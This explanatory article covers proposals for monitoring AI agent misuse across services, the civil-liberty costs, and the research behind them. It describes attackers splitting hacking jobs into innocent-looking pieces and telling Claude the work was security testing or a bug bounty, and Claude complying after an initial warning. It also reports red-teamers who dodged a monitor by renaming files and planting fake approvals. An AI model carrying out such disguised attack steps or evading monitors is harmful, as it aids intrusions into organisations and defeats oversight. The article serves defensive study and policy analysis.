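# Cross-platform monitoring of AI agents and its costs to civil liberties

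## Why monitoring across services has been proposed

Cross-platform monitoring of AI agents means linking records of agent activity from more than one service to find misuse. It is still mostly a proposal. Researchers, policy institutes and some AI companies have argued for parts of it because a person who wants an AI system's help with a crime can split the task across services so that no single record looks criminal.

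An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or email. Unlike a chatbot that only explains how to book a flight, an agent can find the flight, fill in the forms and pay for it. Most people use agents through a provider, a company that runs the models for its customers and can see their requests. Customers open accounts with the provider, and a determined customer can easily open several. Each continuous run or conversation within an account is a session, with its own memory of what the user and the agent have said and done. A campaign is a set of actions that serve one harmful goal, spread over sessions, accounts, services or targets.

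Providers look for misuse, commonly with a second AI model that reads a session and scores how suspicious it is. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that this monitor evaluates one transcript at a time, so it misses any harm that only shows when several transcripts are read together. A request to map a network, a request to check whether some passwords work and a request to sort a customer database could all be routine work for a systems administrator, but they could also be three steps in a data theft.

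### The GTG-1002 operation

The best-known example became public in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers broke into a handful of their targets.

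A human operator began by entering a target. The attackers' software then split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system, testing a credential or extracting data, and assigned each one to an instance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The software tracked the operation, stored the results and chose the next phase, while each instance of Claude received only a task that looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

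Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic found the attack by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own report is vaguer, and attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". The fullest account is the sworn testimony of Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). According to Graham, one of several automated detection systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Over the next ten days, staff traced the operation and banned accounts. They found a network of many accounts, each using separate instances of the model for parts of the attacks. Those parts often seemed benign until investigators put them together.

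An automated alert probably started the inquiry, and joining records showed how far the operation reached, but all of those records belonged to one company. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence for linking sessions and accounts within a provider, but much weaker evidence for linking them across providers.

Outsiders could check very little of this. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quoted the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses and file fingerprints) that let other defenders search for the same intruder. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but noted that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to intervene. The Stack's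 *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who complained that there was not even an "attribution hint", and the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also pointed to the missing technical detail. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the automation figure. In remarks that heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reprinted, he asked why the models would give attackers 90 percent of what they wanted when everyone else got obstruction and hallucinations.

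Anthropic answered some of this through Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, who told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with firms and laboratories that have sharing agreements with it. Klein also conceded that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, and that they reviewed its output between steps. On attribution, Klein and Graham pointed to the attackers' infrastructure, a list of targets that matched Chinese intelligence interests, regular office hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday. Nobody outside the company can test this evidence, and MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, lists the group only as a "likely" China-linked actor. The percentage is even less well supported, because Anthropic's report applies it to "tactical operations", the web summary to the whole campaign,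 and Graham to work that previously required humans, all without a count of tasks.

For monitoring, the exact percentage matters less than whether splitting a job hides its purpose, and some evidence that it does is independent of Anthropic's account. Brown and colleagues built their own split attack, and a standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. Doubts about what the models can do are also weaker now. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite tests from April 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a 32-step simulated network intrusion from start to finish, though the network was small and weakly defended.

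### The Mexican breach and the spread of the method

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used two companies' AI models to break into Mexican government systems. The industrial security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from one part of the operation, an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and refined the tools, including a 17,000-line program with 49 modules. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and turned it into structured Spanish text. Inside the utility's office network, Claude picked out a server that connected to industrial equipment and tried long lists of passwords on it. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

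The extent of the wider breach is disputed. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) reported that Mexico's tax authority had found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, that the national electoral institute had identified none in recent months, and that the state of Jalisco denied any intrusion into its own systems. Researchers at the firm Gambit Security discovered the attack without using pooled records. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), they were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they came across publicly available evidence of the attack, including long conversations with Claude. The attacker had told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay people for reporting flaws in their systems.

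Mittelsteadt and colleagues see the Mexican breach as an early sign of attacks that no single provider can fully observe. They also cite an experiment in which splitting the writing of malicious code between two models succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the models worked alone. The breach only partly fits their argument. Dragos reports that the attacker gave each model a different job, but does not suggest that this was meant to hide the attack. Claude's share of the work included the planning and the attack tools, and would have looked suspicious enough without OpenAI's records. Linking activity between companies would really be needed against an attack split so finely that each provider sees only harmless pieces, and neither GTG-1002 nor the Mexican breach was clearly an attack of that kind. An attacker can also avoid monitoring by providers altogether by running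 a freely downloadable model on private machines.

Still, attackers have continued to use several models. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, discusses the Mexican breach alongside activity from June 2026 in which attackers again used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to solve problems as they came up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It concludes that the operating model of GTG-1002 has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the scaffolding. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they show who can use the method but are weak evidence of how common it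 is.

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, and connects with Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until no product flagged it. Defenders who rely on fixed signatures will struggle against this. The obvious alternative is to watch behaviour over longer periods and in more places, which requires records about many more people.

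### Three measures for visibility

The debate over such records goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which appeared more than a year before Anthropic's disclosure. In it, Chan, Ezell and colleagues asked how societies could learn "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. They examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, which they presented as options for study rather than measures to adopt at once.

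An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to the services it deals with. The weakest form shows only that some agent is involved. A stronger form identifies a particular agent, and may come with an "agent card" that lists its permissions, its safety tests, its developer or even its user. Designers have to decide which of the agent's outputs carry the label and who can read it. With these identifiers, a bank could refuse agents that lack certain security guarantees, and a regulator who received complaints about a scam could trace the transactions to a provider and ask it to shut the agent down.

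Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behaviour as it happens, so that the provider can step in. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools, because the system has to decide quickly. It does not require storing the conversation. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes an abusive message without keeping a chat log, and they note that some cloud companies already offered business customers a no-logging option on these terms. They also note that some behaviour is a problem only when many agents do it together. A thousand agents moving money quickly at the same time may cause harm even if one doing so would not, and a monitor needs information about all of them to detect this.

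Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. They let investigators reconstruct an incident and connect it to a user's choices, even when the harm appears months later. This may require keeping logs long after the agent has stopped running, and merging the logs of several agents when one has continued another's work.

All three measures rely on the provider, which already sees an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues noted that this leaves a gap, because a user might combine systems from different companies into one agent, and no single component might seem important enough to watch. To close this gap, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose lasting, checkable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would share signs of attack. They also want governments to study a sensing network modelled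 on CRISP, an existing government programme.

### Records of people who have done nothing wrong

Cross-platform monitoring of agents would work like a government programme that tracks a hostile hacking campaign. The agency running such a programme gathers data from many networks because the same intruder may leave one faint trace in each. In both cases, nobody can tell in advance which innocent-looking records belong to a campaign, so the system has to examine many that belong to none. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built, for example, compares each new request with groups of earlier conversations from other users, nearly all of whom are innocent.

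Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over a large share of people's errands, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, and it will be easier to collect than before because it passes through a few companies. They propose limiting collection according to the risk of the activity and giving investigators access to identifiable records only for a compelling reason. In a blog post on the paper, Chan adds that services might turn away agents from unapproved companies, which would leave people with agents that do not serve them well.

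Function creep is the use of data or powers beyond their original purpose. A database that companies build to catch hackers could later help someone find tax evaders, undocumented migrants or the organisers of a protest, and the people in it would have no say in the change. Representative Delia Ramirez raised this worry in a written statement at the same congressional hearing where Graham asked for stronger channels between AI laboratories and the government. She accused the Department of Homeland Security of keeping Chicago police records in violation of rules against domestic spying, and of using AI to review social media on a scale that could chill free speech.

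Monitoring agents across services puts several liberties at risk. The most obvious is privacy, since an agent may handle its user's letters, medical questions and bank account. Freedom of speech and association suffer if people avoid lawful subjects or lawful company because someone may be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. It is also hard to read and ask questions anonymously once a lasting identifier links a person's activity across services. People may be treated unfairly too, because a system that links accounts can link the wrong ones, and a person who loses access to several services at once needs to know why and have a way to appeal. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that relied on the key alone would have blamed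 the company.

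## Detecting misuse split across sessions and accounts

A stateful monitor is a detection system that analyzes new activity together with records of earlier sessions. Researchers have tried two main ways of building one. One groups similar requests, regardless of who sent them, and looks for groups that together constitute an attack. The other keeps a running record on each user. The choice matters to the people being monitored because grouping compares conversations from unrelated users, while keeping a record on each user works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to whom.

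### How researchers simulate a split attack

The 43 percent success rate that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which paired a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complies. The goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention a flaw, and the weak model then inserted one. The test covered three flaws for each of 100 programming problems, and GPT-4 graded the results. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Claude 3 Opus paired with Llama 2 70B produced the 43 percent rate, but another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded 25 percent of the time alone and only 31 percent when paired with Opus.

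In this experiment, the strong model's provider received only an ordinary programming request, so a complete record of its traffic would have contained just routine code. The incriminating step happened on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its developer publishes the trained parameters.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against this kind of attack. The attacker uses a weak model without safeguards to break a dangerous question into innocuous ones, send those to a strong model with safeguards, and assemble the replies. On fifty multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3 percent of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6 percent. The best conventional jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model out of refusing,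 reached 18.7 percent. Some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, but the gap between the methods is large.

The attack that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 does the same with agents. A supervisor model receives the whole task and gives pieces of it to worker agents, each in a fresh session under a different account. It describes every piece as ordinary engineering work, stores the results in a database and combines them. The researchers tested the attack on ten hard problems from Cybench, a set of security competition tasks. The supervisor, an open-weight OpenAI model called gpt-oss-120b, solved none of them alone. With up to ten GPT-5.2 workers it solved about 37 percent. Dropping the disguise raised that only to 40 percent, so hiding the purpose barely reduced the attacker's success. When the work was split more finely, among up to twenty workers, the success rate fell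 to 20 percent. Ten problems are too few to measure that drop precisely, but it suggests that attacks become less effective when tasks are split too finely.

Real attackers do something similar, though it is often unclear whether they mean to hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same narrow time windows. Each account seemed to have its own technical job, such as working on a browser extension or a private network. OpenAI put many of these requests in a "gray zone", where the same words could come from a criminal or a software developer.

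### Grouping similar requests from different users

Brown and colleagues' defense against their own attack starts with an ordinary monitor. For each new request, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini in the tests) reads the session so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

A second program, called an embedding model, converts the text into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. The system compares this vector with the centre of each cluster of past requests by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The cluster with the largest total is the closest match. If that total is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the closest cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. The system stores each cluster's most suspicious past excerpts, without duplicates and ranked by score.

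Most requests go no further, but the system calls a second language model in two situations. The first is when the new request scores high by itself, but not high enough for immediate refusal. The second is when the sum of the cluster's highest scores passes a threshold and enough separate excerpts exceed a minimum score. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would have triggered alone. The second model reads a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious excerpts, labelled by session, then allows or refuses the new request. It is instructed to give more weight to a pattern across sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions a vulnerability or a bug bounty. The instructions also include the admission that the policy "can over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work".

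Clustering makes this fast enough for live traffic. Comparing a request with cluster centres takes work that grows only with the number of clusters, while re-sorting all stored transcripts for each request would take work that grows with the square of the number of transcripts. About 99 percent of requests had almost no added delay.

The grouping ignores names and accounts, so an attacker gains little by opening a new account. But it can also put an innocent programmer's excerpt in a cluster, where it becomes evidence against a stranger.

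To test the monitor, the researchers scattered attack conversations among innocent ones from coding agents, web-browsing agents and similar sources. They measured recall, the share of real misuse a monitor catches, and the false positive rate, the share of innocent activity it wrongly flags. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and an innocent conversation counted as a false positive if it received a refusal. The table gives Brown and colleagues' main results.

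| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, same false positive rate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, loose setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

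Catching split campaigns gets harder as innocent traffic grows. To catch around 85 percent of campaigns, the stateful monitor had to refuse about 3 percent of innocent conversations when there were ten for each harmful one, and 4.3 percent when there were a hundred. Brown and colleagues write that the monitor's advantage also narrows, but their figures alone do not establish this, because the lead is roughly 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and 11 in the heavier, at different false positive rates. The method needs attack fragments that resemble each other and a provider that can first filter out much of the unrelated traffic. The study did not test the mixture a large commercial service would have, with far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one.

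Detection was also faster. At the loose setting, the slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor, which also caught fewer campaigns. Speed matters for theft and sabotage because a correct alarm is of little use after the last step.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, and they could see all its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so the designers made the system check several related clusters at once. Some attackers planted fake approvals and classifier results in their conversations to mislead the second model, but the monitor still caught 528 of 644 such sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to detect, because people looking for a working jailbreak tend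 to try variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still finish part of a task undetected.

### Keeping an inventory for each user

Isak and Dressman (2026) built a system, *Magnet*, that records what users have obtained and ignores what they say they want. They reason that a cover story can make almost any request sound innocent, while the model's output is harder to disguise.

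Magnet uses a list, written in advance by experts, of the capabilities that each kind of attack requires, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's side of the conversation and marks every listed capability as present or absent. Magnet combines the results from all of a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a capability that appears once stays in the user's inventory permanently. When the inventory covers a chosen fraction of the capabilities required for any attack, Magnet flags the user and reports which ones it found. An analyst can check this report more easily than a suspicion score alone.

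To produce test material, Isak and Dressman had experts divide two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, into a few steps with harmless explanations. They ran each goal on nine models in three ways: all steps in one prompt, one step after another in a single session, and each step in a fresh session. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7 percent with one prompt, 26 percent with a single session, and 37.4 percent with fresh sessions. For two of the models, splitting made no meaningful difference.

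The detection test used 336 scenarios. Those counted as innocent consisted of real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and attacks that had failed. Judging each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0 percent. A third detector, which kept the twenty most suspicious messages from a user's history and judged them together, caught 72.0 percent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was about 95 percent for all three.

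Those percentages are consistent with a set of 168 attacks, of which Magnet caught 126, the twenty-message memory 121 and the single-session judge 75. Almost all of the improvement over the single-session judge therefore came from remembering earlier sessions in some form, since the two designs that did so differed by only five attacks. Magnet had a clearer advantage in another test, in which an attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. The copies pushed other evidence out of the twenty-message memory, and its recall fell from 59 to 43 percent. Magnet's recall fell less, from 73 to 66 percent, because a repeated capability adds nothing to its inventory.

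An inventory that never shrinks helps detect patient attackers, but a security teacher or a crime novelist could also collect the parts of several attacks over years of lawful use. The 336 scenarios do not show how often that would happen.

Isak and Dressman also assumed that the attacker keeps one account. Someone who opens a new account for each step starts each time with an empty inventory, unless the provider links the accounts through correlators such as payment cards or device fingerprints. Because experts write the list, Magnet also misses any attack that nobody has thought to describe. Clustering has neither weakness, but it depends on resemblance, and the parts of a phishing kit need not resemble each other. An attacker who sends dissimilar parts through unconnected accounts could defeat both systems. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) formalizes the problem.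 In its model, each request would pass a monitor that saw it alone, and the attack succeeds once the cooperating accounts together hold every answer they need, regardless of which account asked for which.

### Longer records and early alarms

Azarafrooz (2026), of the security company Intrinsec AI, found in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that a monitor that sees every session can do worse than one that reads each session alone. The study compared three detectors that used the same Claude model. The first judged each session alone, the second read the full log of user messages in order, and the third read only a ranked memory of fifty excerpts. Each set of tests contained 26 attacks and 28 innocent scenarios.

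In the easier set, every attack had at least one session that looked suspicious on its own, and the three detectors caught 26, 23 and 25 attacks respectively. For the harder set, another AI model rewrote the suspicious sessions, up to six times each, to get them past the single-session judge. That judge then caught 14 attacks, the full-log reader 13 and the ranked memory 19. The full-log reader caught five attacks that the single-session judge missed, but missed six that the judge caught. It missed them because a few odd sessions looked like noise among dozens of routine-looking ones, not because it lacked space, since every log fitted easily into the model's reading window.

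The ranked memory also raised fewer false alarms. On 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, it raised three, against seven for the full log and nine for the single-session judge. Azarafrooz points out that when a monitor reads everything together, harmless fragments from several sessions can also combine into an instruction that hijacks it. These results are only suggestive, since they come from 26 attacks and one family of models, but they are evidence against assuming that more records automatically improve detection.

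The most recent benchmark, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi's *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), examines when monitors raise alarms. It tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic conversations between users and agents. When monitors were allowed to flag up to 10 percent of innocent conversations, most configurations caught between 78 and 96 percent of attacks that a user had split into smaller requests. But for the monitors in the main comparison, only 14 to 50 percent of attacks triggered a first alarm when it was useful, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A grace period of four messages raised the share of timely alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five configurations in that check, so some of the early alarms were only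 slightly too early.

Pramod and colleagues also wrote versions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations on most of the models tested. If the purpose is to stop harm, these alarms interrupt or expose people after the danger has passed, though arguably a provider should know who attempted something harmful. The researchers call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that their high detection scores do not make such systems ready for real traffic. One AI model wrote all the conversations and simulated the tools. Each conversation also stands alone, so the benchmark cannot measure how well monitors link sessions.

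### How many flags would be correct

Magnet's precision of about 95 percent depends on a test in which half the scenarios were attacks. Real misuse is much rarer, which lowers precision. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, where outsiders take over agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of mixed test sets. When they assumed that 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, a detector that ranked a random hijacked session above a random normal one 88 percent of the time produced 12.2 false alerts for each true one.

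The calculation applies to any monitor:

precision = (harmful share × recall) ÷ (harmful share × recall + innocent share × false positive rate)

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations and one in 100,000 is harmful, or 1,000 in total. At its strict setting, the stateful monitor has a recall of 0.658 and a false positive rate of 0.0147, so it would correctly flag 658 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 1.47 million innocent ones. Roughly one flag in 2,200 would be correct. An ordinary monitor with 55 percent recall and the same false positive rate would catch about a hundred fewer harmful conversations and wrongly flag just as many innocent ones, so about one flag in 2,700 would be correct.

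| Harmful share of conversations | Correct flags at the strict setting |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 224 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 2,200 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Brown and colleagues measured recall per campaign and counted a whole campaign as caught after one refusal, so the share of individual harmful conversations flagged could well be lower than 65.8 percent. But a single correct flag may lead investigators to an entire campaign, which makes it more useful than the ratio suggests. The false positive rate comes from a hundred-to-one mixture and might change in more ordinary traffic. The result also depends heavily on the assumed figure of one in 100,000, as the table shows.

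Defenders of monitoring reasonably reply that a flag can go through further review before anyone treats it as proof of misuse. The investigation of GTG-1002 began with an automated alert that people then followed up. Suppose a further check kept 90 percent of the correct flags and cleared all but one in a thousand of the false ones. About 590 correct flags and 1,470 false ones would remain, so more than a quarter would be correct, and a team of people could work through them.

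But that check would have to be very good. The 1.47 percent of innocent conversations flagged in the example have already been through the stateful monitor's second model, which looked at the evidence and still refused the request. Whatever misled the first two models may also mislead a third. Further review would also expose innocent customers' conversations to more software and eventually more people. Without further review, the monitor would have to reduce its false positive rate to about one in 150,000 innocent conversations for half its flags to be correct.

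The consequences of a flag matter as much as its accuracy. Wrongly refusing a request may delay a programmer by a few minutes, and quite a few such errors could reasonably be tolerated. The same error rate would be indefensible if each flag led to a closed account or a police report, and worse still if several companies acted on the same flag.

### Campaigns spread over several companies

All measurements so far cover traffic that one operator can see. Brown and colleagues gave their monitor the conversations of all the worker agents, as if one provider had hosted them. Magnet followed a single user identifier. Isak and Dressman expect an attack to succeed more often if the attacker sends each step to whichever company's model is least likely to refuse it, but they leave testing this to future work. Azarafrooz calls for larger test sets that cover several providers. Neither these 2026 studies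 nor the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues split a campaign between companies and compare separate with pooled monitoring. The benefit of pooling records across companies is therefore an inference from results within a single company.

The inference is reasonable for attackers who split a job across companies. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, and similar fragments remain similar when they go to different companies. If an attacker splits a job equally among five providers, each may hold too little for its own clusters to reach the threshold, while a combined cluster would pass it. But if an attacker stays with one company, the other four add only innocent conversations, and the monitor performed worse when harmful requests made up a smaller share of the traffic.

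Pooling would also bring together agents with different tools, which could make detectors less reliable. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, where none ranked hijacked sessions above normal ones more reliably than chance. Within a single benchmark, the detectors' ranking reversed when training covered fewer than about half of the tools. A general language model with written instructions and no special training transferred much better. But with an open-weight model and a 2 percent attack rate, fewer than one in ten of this detector's alerts would have been correct.

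There is better evidence that attackers move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operation had used more than one AI model. In its 2025 report, OpenAI said it had used Anthropic's published account of an influence operation to link that operation to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had disrupted the year before. In another case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside reporting, had also been used to send phishing messages.

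The companies made these connections without a shared database of conversations. They compared findings about people they already suspected, which exposes far fewer bystanders than searching everyone's traffic for unknown campaigns. But the connections came late, after at least one organisation had finished an investigation. Some gaps also remained. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had asked how to automate further work with DeepSeek, another company's model, but could not confirm whether they did so. In the Mexican breach, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to a news report that Schneier reproduces in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit Security's claims and banned the accounts. A provider could search its own records for warnings like Claude's before asking for anyone else's records.

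### Models on the attacker's own machines

Records shared between providers cannot cover a model that an attacker runs privately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored". Developers cannot recall the copies, and people have altered thousands of these models to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to disable safeguards, but highly motivated attackers are the concern. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers need a different margin of safety for these models because most protective measures that work during use are unavailable after release.

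How much this weakens monitoring depends on what the downloadable models can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the gap between them and the best closed models has narrowed considerably. It cites OpenAI's tests from August 2025, in which gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier model on questions about practical biology and troubleshooting.

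In Brown and colleagues' attack experiments, gpt-oss-120b supervised the attack but could solve none of the ten security problems without GPT-5.2 workers, so the attacker had to send requests through a service where a monitor could look for them. When the researchers replaced gpt-oss-120b with GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5 solved 90 percent of the problems alone and the same 90 percent with disguised GPT-5.2 workers. An attacker with that model and those targets would gain almost nothing from the commercial service and could skip it, leaving no provider with a record of the attack.

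## The data that linking agents and users requires

An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with an AI provider, but still has to contact the systems under attack, whose operators also keep records. Cross-platform monitoring can therefore draw on the logs of both the companies that run agents and the banks, insurers, shops and websites that agents visit. These records vary widely in how much they expose ordinary users. The address of a server that sends out malware may concern no innocent person, while a transcript can contain everything a user told an agent about a divorce.

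### Threat indicators

A threat indicator is a shareable sign of an attack, such as a network address, a typical sequence of actions or a file fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. If two companies find the same fingerprint on their systems, they have almost certainly received the same file, and they can learn this without sharing any customer's records.

Network addresses are less reliable identifiers. A household, an office or thousands of mobile phone users may share one, and cloud companies rent the same address to one customer after another. Meunier and Major (2026) warn in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a new customer may inherit a bad reputation from a block of addresses' earlier use. An address can also help identify a person. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the German politician Patrick Breyer, that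 even an address that changes can be personal data if the website's operator has legal means of finding out who used it.

Indicators such as server addresses and file fingerprints work only after someone has recognised an attack, and only while the attacker reuses the same server or file. GTG-20006's agents, for example, would have produced a new file fingerprint each time they rewrote their malware. Sequences of actions are harder for attackers to change, but a hired security tester may follow the same sequence as a criminal.

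### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier would stay the same when addresses and files change. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose one built around a lasting number, unique to one running agent, which the agent presents to every service it deals with. A cryptographic signature makes the number hard to forge. The number lets a service recognise an agent that returns weeks later, and lets two services that compare logs discover that the same agent visited both. By contrast, the temporary code that keeps a person logged in to a website expires and works only on that site.

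The number comes with details about the agent. Some name those responsible for it, such as the developer, the hosting company and the person who authorised it to act. Others record the delegation chain, meaning which person or parent agent started this agent and which child agents it has started. The rest describe the agent's expected behaviour by listing its underlying model, tools and permitted actions.

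A registry issues each agent a unique number and records whether that number is active or revoked. A service that receives a number can check with the registry whether it is genuine. Whoever runs the registry can therefore shut an agent out of every service that checks with it. This is useful against a hijacked agent, but it would be dangerous if the operator acted on a mistake or under political pressure. Mittelsteadt and colleagues leave open whether platform companies, a consortium or a government should hold this power, and note that the risk of attack grows as registries become more centralised.

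In a fictional example of the scheme, a hospital called Tokenridge General uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent with an identity service, which issues a signed token containing the number Agent85CTQ. According to the token, the number is active, the hospital authorised the agent, the model is OpenModel-7B and the agent may submit claims. The token also names Angela Smith, the employee who delegated her authority to the agent. When the agent contacts an insurer called LLMutual, the insurer's server checks the signature and the number against the registry and lets the agent proceed.

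The agent then starts requesting the patient's past insurance records, which it does not have permission to access. LLMutual's security team blocks it, warns the health sector's information-sharing centre about Agent85CTQ and contacts the hospital. The hospital checks its logs, finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent, and shuts the agent down.

LLMutual noticed the attack because the token listed the permitted actions, and an ordinary access rule against requests for old records would have stopped the agent too. The number became useful only afterwards, when other insurers could use it to search for the same agent. But Angela Smith's name went to an outside company along with the claim, and the company's logs now connect her with an incident she did not cause.

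Identifiers are most useful for spotting trouble among agents whose owners follow the rules, such as the hospital whose agent is hijacked in the example. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that agents running on attackers' own models will mostly carry no identifier, and that sophisticated attackers may change identifiers as they already change network addresses. An agent that works through an ordinary browser may also be indistinguishable from a person. Most of the data that identifiers generate will therefore be about owners who follow the rules.

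### Three designs and the state of standards

Existing designs differ in whom they identify and in how far the identifier travels.

| | OpenID Connect for Agents | Microsoft Entra | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | One running agent, its model and its provider | An agent's account within one organisation | A web address that publishes the agent's keys |
| Link to a person | Identifier of whoever last delegated authority | Optional sponsor, a person or group | None; the draft advises against personal keys |
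| Use between organisations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Calls for revocation, leaves the method open | Administrator disables the agent | Operator removes the key; websites notice at their next refresh |

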